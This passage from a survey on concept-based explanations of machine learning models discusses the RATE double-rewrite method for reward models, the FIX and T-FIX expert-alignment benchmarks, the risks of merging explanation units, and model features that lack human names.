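This test would reject many careless rewrites, but it can't detect changes in anything missing from the list of concepts. In the paper's example, a patient reports a strong headache that gets worse in the light, and the suggested rewrite leaves out the light but adds that the headache began this morning. A doctor might care about that addition, but the test would detect it only if the list included the time of onset. Even then, the test might accept the rewrite, because it allows one or two other changes. The same language model writes the texts, labels them and makes the predictions under study, so it could repeat its mistakes.

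Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, cancel side changes without listing them. They study *reward models*, which score the answers of language models during training. In one experiment, they tested whether a reward model's score depended on whether a film review began with a vowel, which it should not. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the initial vowel seemed to lower the reward by two points.

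Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the spelling mistakes, and its reward was also −5.6. If $R$ is the reward and $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ rewrites text $y$ so that the attribute is present ($w = 1$) or absent ($w = 0$), the effect for a text that originally had the attribute is

$$R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr).$$

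Here the estimate is zero, as it should be. Across the whole dataset, it stayed near zero as the researchers added more mistakes, while the estimate from a single rewrite got steadily worse.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is correct under two assumptions. The side changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must add to the effect of everything else. Spelling correction meets the first assumption because GPT-4o corrects mistakes when rewriting in either direction.

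The shorter complaint doesn't meet it, because removing politeness also shortens the text. A second rewrite might produce "My kettle arrived broken. Could you please send a new one? Thank you." This version has 13 words and an output of 0.43, so politeness now scores 0.05. The error is smaller but remains. Some of it may be unavoidable, since apologies and thanks take words, and someone has to decide whether that extra length is part of what "politeness" means.

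A rewrite can also remove too little. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out that if a program deletes a patient's race from a medical question, a language model may still infer it from the patient's name. Replacing the race with a different one reduces this risk, because the model can use the stated race instead of inferring one.

Tests on texts that people have edited are more independent, and they suggest that plausible concept names don't ensure accurate scores. The CEBaB benchmark from 2022 contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the ambience. *LIBERTy* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark for concept explanations, notes that many popular methods estimated the effects in CEBaB badly and often did no better than a naive method that matched existing reviews by their concepts.

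### Do units match expert knowledge?

In specialist fields, the relevant concepts are those that experts use. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, measured how well automatic units match them on six tasks from medicine, cosmology and psychology. For surgery images and chest X-rays, they compared each unit $g$ with a set $G^*$ of labelled anatomical regions and scored the best overlap:

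$$A(g) = \max_{g^* \in G^*} \frac{|g \cap g^*|}{|g \cup g^*|}.$$

Surgeons labelled the organs in the surgery images, and a pre-trained model labelled the X-rays. The other tasks use formulas that the researchers designed with experts. On maps of matter in the universe, for example, a unit scores well if it contains only voids or only clusters. The benchmark averages the scores over all the pixels, words or time points in the input, and counts zero for any that no unit covers.

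| Task | Whole input as one unit | Random groups | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.465 | 0.108 | 0.364 (SAM) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.215 | 0.043 | 0.342 (Quickshift) |
| Maps of matter | 0.548 | 0.551 | 0.559 (Watershed) |
| Supernovae | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.262 (clustering) |
| Politeness | 0.607 | 0.648 | 0.685 (single words) |
| Emotion | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.118 (single words) |

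Scores from different tasks aren't comparable because each task has its own formula. Quickshift and Watershed segment images using pixel values, and the clustering method merges similar segments of the time series.

The surgery result shows a weakness in the measure. Treating the whole picture as one unit scored higher than every real method, even though such a unit can't distinguish the liver from the gallbladder. A unit that covers everything overlaps with the largest labelled region in proportion to that region's size, so the score of 0.465 means that the region fills about 46% of the average picture. We also learn little from the maps of matter, because random groups did almost as well as the best method. The X-rays and supernovae provide clearer evidence that some automatic units come closer to expert ones than others.

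A good score also doesn't show that a model uses the units, since Quickshift never queries the model.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations that language models write for their own answers. An evaluator model splits each explanation into claims and discards those that don't fit the input or support the prediction. It then groups the rest by expert criterion, such as "age over 65 increases the risk from sepsis", and gives each group a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. Each claim receives the highest score among its groups, and discarded claims receive zero. The final score is the average over all the claims.

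The researchers tested six models in January 2026 with four ways of prompting. These were the best results:

| Task | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Maps of matter | 0.91 | GPT-5.2 |
| Politeness | 0.90 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Supernovae | 0.89 | GPT-5-mini |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.77 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Cardiac arrest | 0.68 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Sepsis | 0.56 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

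More elaborate prompts didn't consistently help, and Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent link between these scores and the accuracy of the answers. A model can therefore be right for reasons an expert would reject, or at least describe its reasons in a way an expert would reject. The benchmark can't distinguish these two cases because it doesn't test whether a claim accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A language model that learned to write like a doctor would score better even if it made its predictions as before.

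The criteria may not be fully independent of AI either. A language model drafted them from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. That could mean the drafts were good, or that experts tend to accept a plausible list.

### Letting readers choose the units

If meaning depends on the reader, it makes sense to let readers choose or merge the units. A radiologist could replace the fourteen superpixels covering the left lung with one unit called "left lung". Merging also reduces the number of queries, because fewer units have far fewer presence vectors. Similarly, Havaldar and colleagues let experts who disagree with their benchmark's criteria substitute their own.

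However, merging units can hide effects. Suppose a model adds 0.15 to a letter's score for politeness and subtracts 0.15 for spelling mistakes. If the reader merges these two units into "writing style", the new unit gets zero for a polite letter with mistakes, although both affect the letter's score.

The program usually has to recompute the scores after a merger, because adding the old scores can give the wrong answer. For example, if a model outputs 1 only when three particular units are all present, and 0 otherwise, each of those units has a Shapley value of 1/3. After two of them merge, the merged unit has a value of 1/2, but adding the old values would give 2/3.

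Letting readers choose the units also makes it easier for them to find what they expect. A manager who believes a model ignores writing style could stop at the score of zero, while one who suspects it rewards politeness might never add a unit for length. Readers who see the scores after each change could keep regrouping until they like the result, just as someone could choose age ranges to make age look unimportant. The survey of Segment Anything warns about a cruder misuse of Explain Any Concept, where someone explains a medical image with unrelated concepts such as cats or trains.

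Readers can reduce this risk by choosing the units before they see any scores and including at least one rival explanation, such as length when the proposed explanation is politeness. They should also keep the scores for the smaller units, so that someone else can check what merging them hid.

### When the model uses something without a name

Marconato and colleagues treat alignment and faithfulness as separate properties, since a unit can exactly match a person's concept even if the model does not use it, and a model can depend on units that no person can name. The two properties don't have to conflict. In Concept Tree, trees built on the economists' groups, which had familiar names, matched the forest about as well as unrestricted trees did.

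Making the units readable conflicts with fidelity to the model when the model uses something outside the reader's vocabulary. Suppose the only units for the complaint are "politeness" and "broken product". The original complaint and the short polite version both have the vector (1, 1), but the classifier gives them 0.54 and 0.38. No surrogate built on those two units can reproduce both outputs.

Holding the units fixed while varying the rest of the text would reveal this gap, and adding a unit for length would close it. But if a model for X-rays relied on a faint noise pattern from one type of scanner, no list of anatomical terms could include that pattern. An image generator that painted out fluid in the lungs might also smooth away the noise, and the explanation would then attribute the noise's effect to "fluid".

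A vocabulary that suits one model may also fail for another. When Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues prompted three language models to propose concepts that distinguished their own predictions, the models gave similar concepts for artificial patient descriptions but different ones for more natural texts. These were only the concepts the models could put into words, so even a vocabulary drawn from the model itself may be incomplete.

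People can learn new concepts, though. A developer who finds the scanner's noise pattern can show radiologists the same X-ray with and without it until they recognize the pattern, and then name it. Until then, anyone explaining the model in familiar terms should report how much its output varies when all the explanation's units stay fixed.
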